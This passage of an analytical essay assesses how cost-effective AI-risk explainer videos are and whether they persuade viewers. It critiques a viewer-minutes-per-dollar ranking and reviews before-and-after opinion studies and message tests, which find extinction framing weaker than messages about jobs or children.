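The post subtracts what a channel earns from what it costs, which makes sense from a donor's point of view but causes another problem. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* cost an estimated $750,000 and earned $500,000, leaving a net cost of $250,000. If it had earned $700,000, the same episodes and listeners would have scored five times as high. If it had broken even, the formula would have divided by zero. Abramovitch acknowledges that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Two of the channels at the top of his ranking make money from their content, so the ranking partly reflects which channels can sell advertising.

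### Wrong inputs and bought views

Several creators said that the post had their numbers wrong. The largest correction came from Trazzi, who found that it underestimated the time people spent on his TikTok clips by about a factor of ten. It also put his costs at $24,000, but he had done only four weeks of funded work at $2,000 a week, or $8,000 in total. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389.

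Abramovitch stood by the cost estimate and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks. Abramovitch argued that if unpaid work counted as free, any creator could improve their score by going without a salary for a while. Trazzi accepted this and calculated a new figure of 160 viewer minutes per dollar from 4.15 million minutes of watch time.

Judging by that figure, the 389 was almost certainly not adjusted for quality, though he had described it that way. The post gave his TikTok clips an overall quality score of 0.1, so 389 QAVM per dollar at a cost of $8,000 would have required about 31 million minutes of watching, more than seven times what he had. The 18 and the 389 both seem to be unadjusted viewer minutes per dollar. With the quality score applied, his result rose from about 2 to about 16, still near the bottom.

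Trazzi thought the quality score of 0.1 was wrong too. People spent most of their viewing time on clips lasting two to four minutes, and 61% of his audience was over 35. He first rated his clips 0.9 for fidelity, then halved that after the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could deserve so much. His overall quality score came to about 1. Correcting the viewing minutes, which was a matter of fact, had raised the clips from 2 to 16 QAVM per dollar, and changing the quality score, which was a matter of judgement, raised them to about 160.

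Miles's corrections were nearly as large. His own channel had 46.4 million viewer minutes rather than 31.6 million, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos, which the post had left out. He had also received only about $300,000 in grants. These figures raise his score from 379 to about 5,700. Chen replied that the original $1 million was meant to include the income Miles gave up by making videos, and at that cost the score would be about 1,700. If the Computerphile videos count, Computerphile's spending on them should count too. With differences this large, a channel's exact place in the ranking isn't informative. The exercise can still be useful, and Abramovitch did say that it shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

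Some channels also buy views by paying YouTube to show their videos as advertisements. Abramovitch and Chen see no harm in this because they include the advertising spending in the cost. But the result is reliable only if someone has measured the watch time, and for several channels they assumed that viewers watch a third of each video. Suppose a podcast buys views of an hour-long episode at three cents each, and each person leaves after 15 seconds. The true result is about 8 viewer minutes per dollar, but the one-third assumption credits each person with 20 minutes and gives about 660.

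Trazzi suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considers at least 20 times too low for a video that people found on their own. The ratio was about 4% for the *AI 2027* video and almost 6% for the Grok video, so most of their viewers had probably chosen to watch. Nanda objected that people who see a video through paid promotion may have very little interest in the subject. Chen agreed that these viewers should count for less, but he couldn't say how much less.

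### The next dollar

A donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy, which may be very different from what past dollars bought on average. Abramovitch acknowledges that he measured the average. Others have used averages like his as forecasts. Mox, a San Francisco venue, advertises a three-month fellowship for 20 emerging creators on a page hosted by Manifold. It says that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes and calls this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". That average comes from channels that had already found an audience. A commenter pointed out that an estimate for the whole field should also include the channels that collapsed, and nobody has collected data on those.

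The host of *Doom Debates*, a channel near the bottom of the ranking, said that most of its expected value lies in the chance that it becomes big later, so he thought it unfair to compare its early costs and views with ten years of Miles's. Abramovitch replied that every creator would make a case for future growth, which would bias the results, and that evaluators of other charities measure the impact that has already happened. Measuring only past impact is probably right for scoring channels, but as a rule for funding it would have excluded the *AI 2027* video, whose channel had no track record.

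### Minutes, views or emails

The programmer Jeff Kaufman questioned whether minutes were the right thing to count. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. The hour-long video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million viewer minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch said he might agree with Kaufman there, but would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He thinks value rises almost in proportion to length, closely enough for a rough estimate.

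Counting views instead reverses parts of the ranking. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, calculated views per dollar from the post's original data. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and AI in Context came second with 36. Rational Animations got 5, having spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined.

Drew Spartz, who makes the channel *AI Species*, proposed using advertising prices to compare views of short and long videos, because advertisers pay for influence over an audience. By his account, a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video. That is roughly what one would expect if value were proportional to length, since ten minutes is 20 times as long as 30 seconds. His own long videos fit this pattern less well, as a 40-minute video earned him about $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one about $4. Advertisers also want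 people to buy a product, which may need a different kind of attention from following an argument about superintelligence.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that if donors want people to act, then they should count actions. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or one for every 40. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced far fewer emails, so its rate must have been below one in 700. Siliconversations had spent the whole video asking for the email. Trazzi therefore suggests replacing viewer minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the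 video asks:

$$\text{Score} = V \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m \times \frac{\text{successful calls to action}}{V}$$

The two *V*s cancel, which leaves the number of actions weighted by the same three judgements. For a campaign video, this is probably better than counting minutes. But as Trazzi recognises, a career change may take years and several videos, and the formula would give all the credit to whichever video contained the last link. A channel could also score well by asking viewers to do something trivial. The 2,000 emails may have come largely from subscribers who were already worried, in which case the larger audience of Rational Animations could still have been more useful for spreading the idea.

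Matt Brooks, another commenter, doubts that any video makes people act. He values short clips because someone who watches one will see more videos on the subject, and a clip may be some TikTok users' first contact with the idea. If he is right, emails would be nearly as bad a measure as minutes, since the benefit would appear on other channels.

### A small share of what people see about AI

Even 10 million views is a small share of the total for videos about AI. *Memes > Doom* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, covers roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos posted that year, which together had over 2 billion views. The researchers searched for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI, transcribed the videos, and used language models to sort them by attitude and topic. They checked samples by hand to decide how strict the sorting should be. Videos by "adopters", who use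 or welcome AI, outnumbered those by "resisters" about three to one.

The analysis weights topics by views. Jokes, memes and visual effects made up 43% of adopter content, and advice about careers and productivity another 25%. Among resisters, the biggest complaint was that AI steals from artists, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19% and job losses at 13%. Existential risk made up 8%, and many of the popular videos in that category were clips of well-known people such as Geoffrey Hinton giving their opinions.

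These shares allow a rough estimate of the audience for existential risk. If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, resister videos had about 500 million views, and existential risk would account for 8% of those, or 40 million. That is about 2% of all the views in the collection. Memes and effects would have about 640 million, 16 times as many.

The estimate could easily be too low. A search for words that signal approval or disapproval may miss a calm documentary, and a video mainly about jobs that spends ten minutes on extinction may count only as a video about jobs. The restriction to 2026 also excludes the *AI 2027* video, whose views would add a quarter to the 40 million. But the estimate could also be too high, because the category includes more than explainers of the usual argument. For example, *Memes > Doom* cites a TikTok warning that AI "can be very demonic".

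Counting minutes watched instead of views would probably change the comparison more than any of this. The average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted over nine minutes, while a clip of dancing pandas lasts a few seconds. Explainers may therefore have a much larger share of the time people spend on videos about AI than of the views. The three-to-one ratio also doesn't show that the public likes AI. A reader of the analysis objected that it classifies what creators post rather than how audiences respond, and a video with 2 million views can have a comment section full of complaints.

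Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 reached the largest audience, although it was not produced as an explainer. It cost nothing and drew roughly ten times as many views as the *AI 2027* video, but a view of a post may last only a second or two, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in attention. Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had also left Anthropic with a public warning that "the world is in peril", and according to Fortune his post reached about 1 million views. The magazine attributes Coxon's far greater reach less to a new argument than to a public that had become more willing to listen. Videos probably also benefit from this kind of timing, which producers can't buy with a larger budget.

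## Does watching or reading one explainer change what people believe?

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Existential Risk Observatory paid 500 Americans and Dutch people to watch a video or read an article about AI and human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% immediately afterwards. Georgiadis (2023) concluded in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* that media coverage can raise awareness of the danger. Other studies have reported average shifts of 1 to 11 points, and in one of them 79% of readers said they had become more concerned. Much of this spread probably comes from whom the researchers asked, how they asked and what they counted, so it is weak evidence of which explainers are the most persuasive.

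### The same question twice

The Observatory recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, with one article or video per survey. All 500 people saw something about AI risk, so there was no comparison group. A commenter on Georgiadis's summary said that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

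On average, the videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than the articles did, a difference too large to put down to chance. In political experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had only a small advantage over a transcript, but they gave people the same message in both forms. The Observatory's videos and articles had different content. The videos included a warning from Elon Musk, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking and a video by PewDiePie, one of the most popular people on YouTube, while the articles came from Salon, Vox and The Washington Post. The videos may have done better because they featured famous people.

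Participants also had to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. On average, 40% of them either named AI for the first time after seeing the item or moved it up their list, with individual surveys ranging from 26% to 64%. The Observatory treats this as a success, and it may be one. But the other 60% didn't rank AI any higher, even though they had just read or watched something about it causing human extinction and could easily have moved it up to please the researchers. This is some evidence that demand effects did not account for all of the results.

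Polite answers could still account for much of the 6.8-point rise. The study had no comparison group that read about something else, so we can't tell how much.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average estimate rose for every item, by between 4 and 11 points, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down produced the 11-point rise in the estimate. Another Time article, by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, was one of the two items that raised the estimate least.

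The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with around 58% for Fox News, and the Fox items raised concern the least. The probability estimates don't fit this explanation very well, since a Fox clip of the White House responding to concerns about AI raised the average by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did. The median hardly moved for the Fox clip. With only 50 people in a group, one person moving from 10% to 90% raises the average by 1.6 points, so five such people would produce the whole 8-point rise even if the other 45 didn't change their estimates.

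The two rounds also show how fast opinion can change outside a study. Before seeing anything, 6.9% of participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction in the first round and 12.3% did in the second. This is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reports. The first round included Dutch participants and the second did not, so the comparison is rough. The Observatory thinks coverage of ChatGPT may explain the increase. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share had roughly doubled again in a later survey of 300 people.

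### How much of the movement is noise?

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a similar design and found a much smaller effect. The researchers polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

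Few people have an exact probability of human extinction in mind. Someone who thinks the risk is "low, but not nothing" may write 10% and then 15% five minutes later, or just as easily the reverse, without having changed their mind. If accidental changes are about equally common in both directions, and the 15% of participants who lowered their estimates did so by accident, then about 15% probably raised theirs by accident too. That leaves 5%, or 25 people out of 500, whom the arguments might have persuaded.

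Even the net gain of 25 people could be due to chance. About 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each of those 175 people had tossed a coin to choose a direction, the number going up would have fallen between 75 and 100 about 95% of the time, so the real result is at the very edge of that range. Some of the people who lowered their estimate may also have had a good reason to, in which case the arguments moved more people than this calculation suggests, though in both directions.

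Noise becomes a serious problem when a researcher counts only the people whose estimates rose, as the Observatory did in one of its measures. It recorded an increase as an effect on awareness and a decrease as no effect. By that rule, the AI Impacts arguments raised awareness in 20% of readers, but a page of random numbers would probably have produced a figure close to 15%. The average is a better measure because random rises and falls mostly cancel out. So noise can't explain the increase in the Observatory's average from 13.5% to 20.3%, although demand effects might.

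AI Impacts also included a control argument that should not have persuaded anyone. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It came third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from the top in how compelling people found it. The researchers call this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

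The result is damaging, but perhaps less than it seems. If the 500 people were divided evenly, only about 45 read each argument. Suppose that individual answers typically shift by 15 points between the two questions. The average shift for a group of 45 would then be uncertain by more than 4 points either way, which is over three times the average effect of the real arguments. A ranking of eleven arguments based on such small groups is mostly luck. It is harder to explain away the ratings of how compelling the arguments were. Perhaps people were rating whether the paragraph seemed true and well written, and a paragraph about AI and music may well have been both. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

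The results also depended on whether people entered their answers with a slider, a text box or a set of buttons with ranges such as 5–25%. People with a slider changed their answers far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. People with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. The researchers think the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A study that used sliders would have found more people "persuaded" than one that used text boxes, even with the same arguments and readers.

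None of this fully explains why the Observatory's average shift was five times as large. Its participants saw a whole article or video, often from a news organisation they trusted, whereas AI Impacts presented a single argument and labelled it as an argument. AI Impacts also asked a different question, about what would happen if very advanced AI were built, and its participants started from an average of 24%, well above where the Observatory's participants ended. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy" and says that it did no careful error checking. Even so, they are the best illustration of how much answers to this kind of question vary for no good reason.

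### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Some researchers don't ask people about their beliefs beforehand, only whether they have changed their minds afterwards. This is cheaper, and the results look much stronger. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a 2025 pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were friends and relatives of the author, Wilson, who recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71. Reading the text and answering the questions took three minutes on average. 79% of participants said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

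Wilson concludes that influencing public opinion about AI risk is highly tractable. The answer options make this conclusion hard to accept. Participants could say that they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five options were therefore on one side, and somebody who picked at random would have become "more concerned" 60% of the time. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3, and random picking would have averaged:

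$$\frac{-1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3}{5} = 1$$

The actual average was 1.5. Only 2% picked "less concerned", compared with the 20% expected from random choice, so people were not choosing at random. But they could also tell which answer the researcher expected, because the list had one way to disagree and three ways to agree.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people asked how their views have changed often report what they think now instead. Someone who was already very worried about AI may tick "much more concerned" because it is the closest option to "very concerned". To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock randomly assigned some people to state their opinion before answering the question about change, which substantially reduced how much they exaggerated the change. According to *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, a note of corrections to the paper,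 questions about change also get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the alternative the paper proposes.

The alternative is to ask people what they think, and then what they would have said if they had not learned the information. *Counterfactual format* explains the method with a survey question about confidence in vaccines, and advises pollsters to "immediately abandon change questions". SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compares the two methods using news of a new COVID variant. When asked directly about change, 39% of people said they were more concerned, but only 17% did with the alternative wording. If Wilson's question exaggerated by the same proportion, his 79% would fall to about 34%. This is only an illustration of how large the problem could be, because the subject and the people were different.

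Wilson randomly assigned each participant to read one of four texts. Because nobody read anything else, the experiment can only compare the texts with each other. The post reports an effect size for concern (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate impact of reading on concern. That number measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern, and the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. If all four had doubled everybody's concern, the effect size would have been zero. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a larger study with a similar gap. The study gave 1,794 people one of several stories about harm from AI, and concern rose after every story, but the write-up does not mention a group that read about something harmless.

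One of Wilson's texts described how worried experts are and mentioned a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. Four out of five of its readers said they had become more concerned, and none said they had become less concerned. AI Impacts tested a similar argument in its polls, with the same 5% figure as an example, but it did worse than all the others at raising people's estimates. A commenter proposed a good explanation, which is that readers moved towards the number they had just seen. The average participant began at 24%, so hearing that experts say 5% should have been reassuring.

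Both results could be genuine. A person might lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 10% and still become more worried, because they hadn't realised that experts took it seriously. A study that counts only higher estimates as success would record this as a failure, even though the person learned something.

### An audience that chose to come

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience at a Harvard University talk thought before and after it. Unlike people on Prolific, who are paid to read about AI, this audience chose to spend a weekday evening, 11 March 2026, at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares collected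 the answers anonymously and are open about most of the study's weaknesses, but the study is still a test of a speaker's persuasiveness by the speaker and his host.

They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same, a much more lopsided split than in the AI Impacts polls. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward moves really were more common than downward ones than if both were equally common. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the ratio would be just as high if everyone who raised their estimate had done so to be polite to the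 speaker.

The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
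| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern makes sense, because newcomers had the most to learn and people who had followed the argument for years had presumably taken it into account already. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly found that people who knew less about an issue tended to respond more to stories about it. The bottom row is much weaker evidence than the others, because the whole decline among self-described experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to follow the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people could have changed their minds for many other reasons.

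Respondents reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone who learned a lot from the talk might have concluded that they had known only a little before, while someone who heard nothing new might have said they knew a great deal. That would create some of the pattern in the table even if real familiarity made no difference.

Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. Because 40–60% and 60–80% were separate ranges, a person who moved from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 points, while a person who moved from 41% to 59% would have counted as no change. These errors may roughly balance across 89 people, but the averages for groups of 10 or 15 are less precise than they look.

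The results leave out half the audience, including forty people who answered only the first survey. Those forty may have been less engaged or less impressed than the people who answered both. If none of them changed their minds, counting them would lower the average shift from 6.4 points to 4.4.

$$\frac{89 \times 6.4 + 40 \times 0}{129} \approx 4.4$$

Most of the audience also agreed with Soares already. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few people were left to persuade. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. People who attend a talk with such an alarming title don't represent the general public well. But like YouTube viewers, and unlike people on Prolific, they chose what to watch.

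People also became more confident in their answers, especially those with little prior familiarity, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour can also make people feel surer about a subject without giving them much more reason to be. The survey did not test whether anyone could explain the argument.

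### Hearing the other side

In the first of its polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. Some participants lowered their estimate even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, and estimates went up slightly overall.

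People were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments, and 40 is a small sample, so other differences between the rounds might be partly responsible for the reversal. It is still striking. One commenter called it embarrassing for humans, which seems a little harsh. For someone who has heard only the case for alarm, the case against it is new information, and it would be stranger if their estimate stayed the same. An opinion poll can't show whether they ended up closer to the truth.

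The same commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply. The Harvard event did something similar. Kestin put objections to Soares that he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, including the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. Soares could answer each one, and estimates went up. The audience, format and speaker all differed from the AI Impacts polls, so the replies may not be the reason. But they plausibly help, because an objection sounds weaker when an expert on the other side gets the last word.

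At the 2023 Munk debate, the objections came from people who believed them. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, four AI researchers debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat before a sold-out audience in Toronto on 22 June. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that it doesn't. The audience voted before and after, and 92% said at the start that they might change their minds.

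Before Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell, 67% of voters agreed that AI was an existential threat. Afterwards, 64% did, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the event's rules. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Von Wendt, 2023) explains why the result means very little. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. Even if 1,000 people had voted each time, a 3-point difference would be within the margin of error for two separate samples. The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. We can safely conclude only that two well-known scientists with equal time did not produce a large shift towards concern in an audience that said it was open to persuasion.

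Von Wendt, who admits to being biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had much the better arguments in the debate but that their opponents' points were easier to grasp. Everyone has heard that people are always afraid of new technology, but few had heard why almost any goal might give a machine a reason to seek power. He recommends that explainers address these familiar objections directly. A commenter who watched the same debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and Tegmark repeated obvious straw men. People who already know the subject may be poor judges of which arguments will persuade a newcomer.

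The opposing side does not always persuade people. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups found a techno-optimistic script unconvincing, though the comparison between the two sides depends on how well that script was written.

Most explainers, including AI in Context's Grok video, are more like the AI Impacts polls that gave no counterarguments than like a debate. But viewers may hear objections afterwards, from LeCun on the news the next day or in the comment section straight away. A survey taken right after a one-sided video measures its effect before viewers have heard these objections, so it probably overstates how far opinion will move in practice.

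### Studies with a comparison group

Researchers have run better experiments with written material. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that all of them would sound alike.

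People who read five headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than people who read nothing did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 in one experiment and 0.25 in another, a modest effect equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The evidence was weaker when people answered on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was 0.31, a smaller shift relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer convincing once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few will usually look true by chance.

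Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested longer texts in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk, which differed in how frightening or hopeful they were. The most frightening article had the largest effect on how people rated the risk. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers of all three articles were also more likely than the control group to support a federal agency to regulate AI. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so the details may not hold up.

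These experiments make it fairly likely that reading about AI risk raises people's estimates of the danger, at least for a few minutes. Demand effects may explain part of the difference. Participants also didn't give a probability in the form that the Observatory or AI Impacts used, so the results can't show whether 1.3 or 6.8 points is closer to the truth.

No randomised experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an AI risk explainer video. The closest is a Cornell University trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered in June. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos. Two are about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, and the third, for the control group, is about the Coase theorem, a result in economics about bargaining. The researchers would then ask participants about jobs,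 redistribution and AI regulation. They have not posted results, and the videos are not about existential risk, but a similar design would work for an AI risk explainer.

For now, the experiments with text are the best substitute, and the similar results for video and long text in *Let's Get Reel* suggest that their findings may apply reasonably well to videos. But reading a few headlines is very different from watching a good presenter for half an hour, and makers who spend over $150,000 on a video might want to know for certain whether the findings apply. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each three-minute response. At that rate, a charity could pay 2,000 people to watch 35 minutes of video, including a control group of 1,000 who watch something unrelated to AI, for roughly $36,000.

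## Which messages work, and does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

A charity that can't afford to test a finished video can test the sentences in it. The Seismic Foundation tested messages this way in October 2025, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children rather than extinction. Some critics of AI risk explainers would give similar advice, but because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Several tests suggest that extinction is a weak message for the general public. The best experiments on distraction found little sign of it, but they measured only part of what worries the critics.

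### Ranking eighteen messages

Seismic tested messages online with 1,063 Americans over two days. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

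Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. Suppose that one question shows these four invented messages:

- AI could take your job.
- Chatbots are giving your children dangerous advice.
- AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon.
- AI could wipe out humanity.

Someone who picks the job message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least has ranked five of the six possible pairs. The job message ranks above the other three, and the messages about children and weapons both rank above the extinction message. Only the order of the children and weapons messages is unknown. People find this easier than putting 18 messages in order, and they can't rate every message highly.

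Each person in Seismic's test saw 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times in total. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 400 votes for best and 100 for worst, would score:

$$\frac{400 - 100}{1{,}000} = 0.3$$

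Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. The message about weapons of mass destruction appealed modestly, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception may matter to anyone making YouTube videos.

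The method is seriously limited because every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are effective. Suppose the four invented messages would lead 20%, 19%, 18% and 17% of people in one country to write to a representative, and 20%, 5%, 2% and 0% in another. Both countries could produce the same ranking, although a campaign about extinction would be almost as good as any other in the first country and useless in the second.

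Seismic also didn't ask for people's opinions before and after they saw the messages, or compare these people with others who had seen none. A message may win because people already agree with it. In Seismic's earlier survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, so a sentence about jobs may be compelling without changing anyone's mind. It may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

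Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Existential risk may have done badly partly because its three messages were poor, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style.

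### Experiments that compare groups

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026. The Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, summarises the results. On the Lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

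Jobs did much worse here than in Seismic's test, and the top theme was one Seismic had left out. The best message therefore depends a good deal on which other themes are tested. But extinction came last both times, in different countries and with different methods, so its low ranking is more believable than any other theme's.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The Lab presumably rescaled its index so that the top harm scored 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean it was one-seventh as effective. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who had read about different harms. The Lab planned to have eight groups in each country, according to its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. If the British trial followed that plan, each group had about 430 people,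 and petition signing would have to differ by around 6 percentage points between two groups to be distinguishable from chance.

A 2025 experiment in the journal *Science Communication* better shows how far a one-sided text can move people. In May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a similar article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. The articles covered everyday matters such as health care, public safety and schools. The analysis included about 3,000 people. The table compares the readers of each article with people who saw only the definition, on scales from 1 to 7.

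| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

Bad news about AI moved opinions at least twice as far as good news. It made people more pessimistic about AI but increased their support for regulation much less, which matters to makers of explainers who hope that worry will lead people to demand new laws. The article on risks also slightly reduced people's faith that science can solve problems.

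The true effects may be smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the article groups with 829 and 877. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

A single sentence has much less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, some participants read a warning that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and others read that it could make people safer and improve their lives. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the warning, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence and 58% among those who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference. This is weak evidence that the way animators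 draw a superintelligence matters little, because a still picture in a survey is a much weaker stimulus than a film.

### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor results. People avoid reminders of their own death and, according to terror management theory, respond to them by holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

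Research on other subjects supports all three tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them affects how people respond to messages about AI. Their results do allow a rough check.

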